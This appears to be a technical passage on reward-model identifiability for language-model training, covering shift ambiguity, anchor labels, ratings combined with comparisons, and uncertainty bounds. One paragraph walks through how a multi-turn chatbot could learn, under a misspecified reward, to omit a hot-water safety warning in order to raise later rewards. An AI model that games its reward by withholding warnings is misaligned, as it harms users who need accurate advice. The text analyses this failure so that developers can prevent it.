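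The proof solves two equations. If an action leads to two states with equal probability and its expected reward is 1, the rewards a and b for those states satisfy 0.5a + 0.5b = 1. Suppose the probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1, and we want an expected reward of 100. Then 0.9a + 0.1b = 100, so a = 124.75 and b = −122.75. A solution always exists, because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

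The theorem doesn't apply to a reward that depends only on the state and the action, such as a reward model r(x, y) for single responses. The expected reward is then the reward itself, so changing the probabilities of the next states can't alter it. The theorem also doesn't cover noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, which determine how reward is split between an action's outcomes but leave potential shaping undetermined. Potential shaping stays harmless when the probabilities change, although states that were unreachable in training can still have arbitrary rewards.

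The prompt shift causes a different transfer problem when a response influences the next prompt. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to maximise total reward over a conversation, using a reward model trained on comparisons of single responses. If the chatbot gives response A, the user leaves satisfied, and the total is 2. If it gives response B, which omits the warning about hot water, the user returns to ask about a stain that has set. Response B has a reward of 1 and the best answer to the second question has a reward of 0, so the total is 1 and A is better. Adding 10 to the rewards for the second question changes no comparison within a prompt, but it raises the total after B to 11, so the chatbot would learn to omit the warning.

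Potential shaping would lower the reward for B by 10 to offset the higher rewards that follow. Training a reward model on separate prompts does nothing to enforce that adjustment.

### Data that fix the level

Theorem 4.1 in the same paper describes when a second source of data helps. Two sources are incomparable if each can distinguish some pair of reward functions that the other cannot. Combining incomparable sources always leaves less ambiguity than either source alone, because each rules out some changes to the reward that the other cannot detect.

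Comparisons within a prompt and a rating of a single response are incomparable in this sense. Suppose comparisons show that A's reward is one higher than B's, and B's is one higher than C's. The absolute values are still unknown. A rating of A shows that its reward is 2 but gives no information about B or C. Together, the two sources determine that the rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The theorem guarantees only that combining the sources removes some ambiguity, and it assumes unlimited data and a correct model of both sources.

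Ratings fix the level because a model that fits them has to match their average. For the responses to one prompt, let each error be the reward minus the rating. The mean squared error then splits into two parts:

mean squared error = variance of the errors within the prompt + (average reward − average rating)².

Adding a constant to all the rewards for the prompt leaves the first part unchanged but alters the second.

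Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to test what the second part contributes. They trained small reward models on four rated responses to each of 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. One version used the correct average rating for each prompt, another used averages shuffled between prompts, and a third left out the second part. The table gives results for models with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged over five training runs and tested on 1,123 new prompts.

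| Average ratings in training | Average helpfulness of the selected 30 per cent | Accuracy on pairs within a prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| Shuffled | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| Left out | 3.226 | 76.1% |

The correct averages improved selection in every run, but the version without them was the most accurate within prompts. A benchmark of pairs would therefore have given the highest score to a model that was worse at selection. The improvement of about 0.12 is modest, since the models without correct averages already beat random selection by roughly 0.4.

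Coarser labels can also fix the level. Fang and colleagues use anchor labels, which record whether a response's utility exceeds each of two thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂. They developed the method for the Gaussian reward model, in which comparisons leave both the shift and the scale free. A response with mean r and standard deviation s passes threshold k with probability

qₖ = Φ((r − τₖ) / s).

Writing zₖ = Φ⁻¹(qₖ) turns this into r − τₖ = s zₖ. The two thresholds give two equations in two unknowns, whose solution is

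s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

Their Proposition 2 states that the two passing probabilities determine the mean and standard deviation of every response. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and response A passes the first 97.7 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent of the time. Then z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and r = 2. If the mean were 20 and the standard deviation 10, A would still pass the first threshold 97.7 per cent of the time, but it would pass the second 96.4 per cent of the time, so the second threshold is needed to distinguish the two cases. In the Bradley-Terry model, where the size of the noise is fixed by assumption, one threshold is enough to determine the level.

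A developer who wants to reject unacceptable answers can define a threshold as "acceptable" and ask about it directly.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known means and standard deviations. They generated 10,000 training examples, simulated several votes for each comparison, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The model with anchor labels recovered both quantities better than a Gaussian model trained on comparisons alone, and kept that advantage even when they corrupted up to 40 per cent of the anchor labels. They measured recovery partly by the correlation between estimated and true values, which would reveal shifts that differ between prompts, but not a constant added to every reward or a change of scale.

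Their tests on real preference data provide less evidence about the level. The anchor labels came from an existing Skywork reward model or from language models acting as judges, not from people. All the Skywork reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski examined had learned from comparisons, so labels from such a model may pass on that model's own undetermined levels. Adding these labels to the Gaussian model raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2 to 82.1 per cent in one case. But that benchmark compares responses within prompts, and the gain could come from what the Skywork model had learned about response quality.

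Labellers could also compare responses to different prompts, which would link the prompts' separate comparison graphs. If each of 33,000 prompts has a connected graph, 32,999 well-chosen pairs would join them all, although labellers would have to judge each pair many times to estimate its reward gap precisely. The rewards would then be identified up to one constant shared by the whole dataset. That is enough to keep the best 30 per cent of a pool, but rejecting answers below an acceptable standard also requires at least one label tied to that standard.

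The instructions should ask which response answers its own question better, so that labellers don't judge how pleasant the situations are.

### Do ratings measure the right thing?

Ratings may replace an unknown level with a biased one, because some raters are stricter than others and a rater may mark down every answer to an unpleasant question. Lee and colleagues treat a disturbance common to all ratings of a prompt as a nuisance, and taking differences between ratings removes it. This makes sense for choosing among responses to the same prompt, but taking differences also removes the quality those responses share, which is needed to select across prompts.

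The HelpSteer datasets suggest that how much ratings differ between prompts depends on how people collect them. Differences between prompts account for about a quarter of the variance in helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer and almost none in HelpSteer2. The responses, raters and rating procedures all differed, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski can't tell which of these is responsible. In HelpSteer2, the ratings of two responses to the same prompt were slightly negatively correlated (−0.08), possibly because people rated each response partly by contrast with the other. That would make ratings behave more like comparisons.

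Ratings and preferences mostly agree within a prompt, but ratings often miss distinctions that labellers make when comparing responses. In 6,667 HelpSteer2 training pairs for which labellers stated a preference, the preferred response had the higher helpfulness rating 82 per cent of the time, the same rating 16 per cent of the time and a lower one 2 per cent of the time. These figures can't show whether ratings would agree with preferences between responses to different prompts.

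A developer can limit the damage from biased ratings by learning the gaps between responses from comparisons and letting ratings enter the loss only through each prompt's average. If each response's reward could be set independently, that bias would shift the prompt's average reward without changing which response scores highest. In a neural network, changing the average can also change the gaps, which may explain the small loss of within-prompt accuracy in the experiment with correct averages.

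Whether a rating is biased also depends on the decision it informs. If a developer wants to know which answers users would accept, asking about acceptability measures the right thing, even if acceptability differs from preference. To use general helpfulness ratings instead, the developer would need evidence that they agree with acceptability ratings.

### How fast the uncertainty then falls

Once the data include labels tied to the level, uncertainty about the shift becomes sampling uncertainty. Return to two responses with independent normal priors of variance 1, and suppose unlimited comparisons have already determined the gap. The variance of A's reward is then 0.5. Now m people rate A, and each rating equals the reward plus independent noise with variance 1. The variance of A's reward becomes

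1 / (2 + m).

Suppose instead that all the raters share an error with a variance of 0.25 about this prompt. The average of m ratings then has an error variance of 0.25 + 1/m, and the variance of A's reward is 1 / (2 + 1/(0.25 + 1/m)).

| Ratings of A | Variance of A's reward, independent errors | Variance of A's reward, with a shared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
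| 10 | 0.083 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.0098 | 0.17 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.17 |

Ten independent ratings reduce the variance further than any number of comparisons could. B's reward becomes as certain as A's, because the gap between them is known. If the ratings share an error, the variance levels off again, at 0.17, and only a different kind of evidence about the raters could reduce it further.

Fang and colleagues prove a more general result for anchor labels. They approximate the mean and the logarithm of the standard deviation with K adjustable terms each, and bound the combined error in the two functions, with probability at least 1 − 2e⁻ᵗ, by a constant times

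√(1 + 1/λ) K^(−α/d) + (1/λ) √((K + t) / n_pref) + √((K + t) / n_anc).

Here n_pref is the number of comparisons, n_anc is the number of anchor labels, λ is the weight of the anchor labels in the loss, d is the number of features, and α measures how smooth the true functions are. The first term is the error from approximating those functions with only K terms. The other two shrink as the two datasets grow, but extra comparisons don't reduce the last one, so they can't make up for a shortage of anchor labels.

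If K grows at the best rate, the bound falls in proportion to n^(−α/(2α + d)), where n is the size of the smaller dataset. With α = 2 and d = 10, the exponent is −1/7, so halving the bound takes 128 times as much data. Estimating a flexible function of many features is usually this slow, with or without a shift. Stronger assumptions about the form of the reward would improve the rate.

If every member of an ensemble trains on ratings as well as comparisons, the spread of their rewards for a single response can be a useful guide to where to collect more ratings. When the members disagree about a prompt's level, another rating for that prompt can reduce the disagreement.
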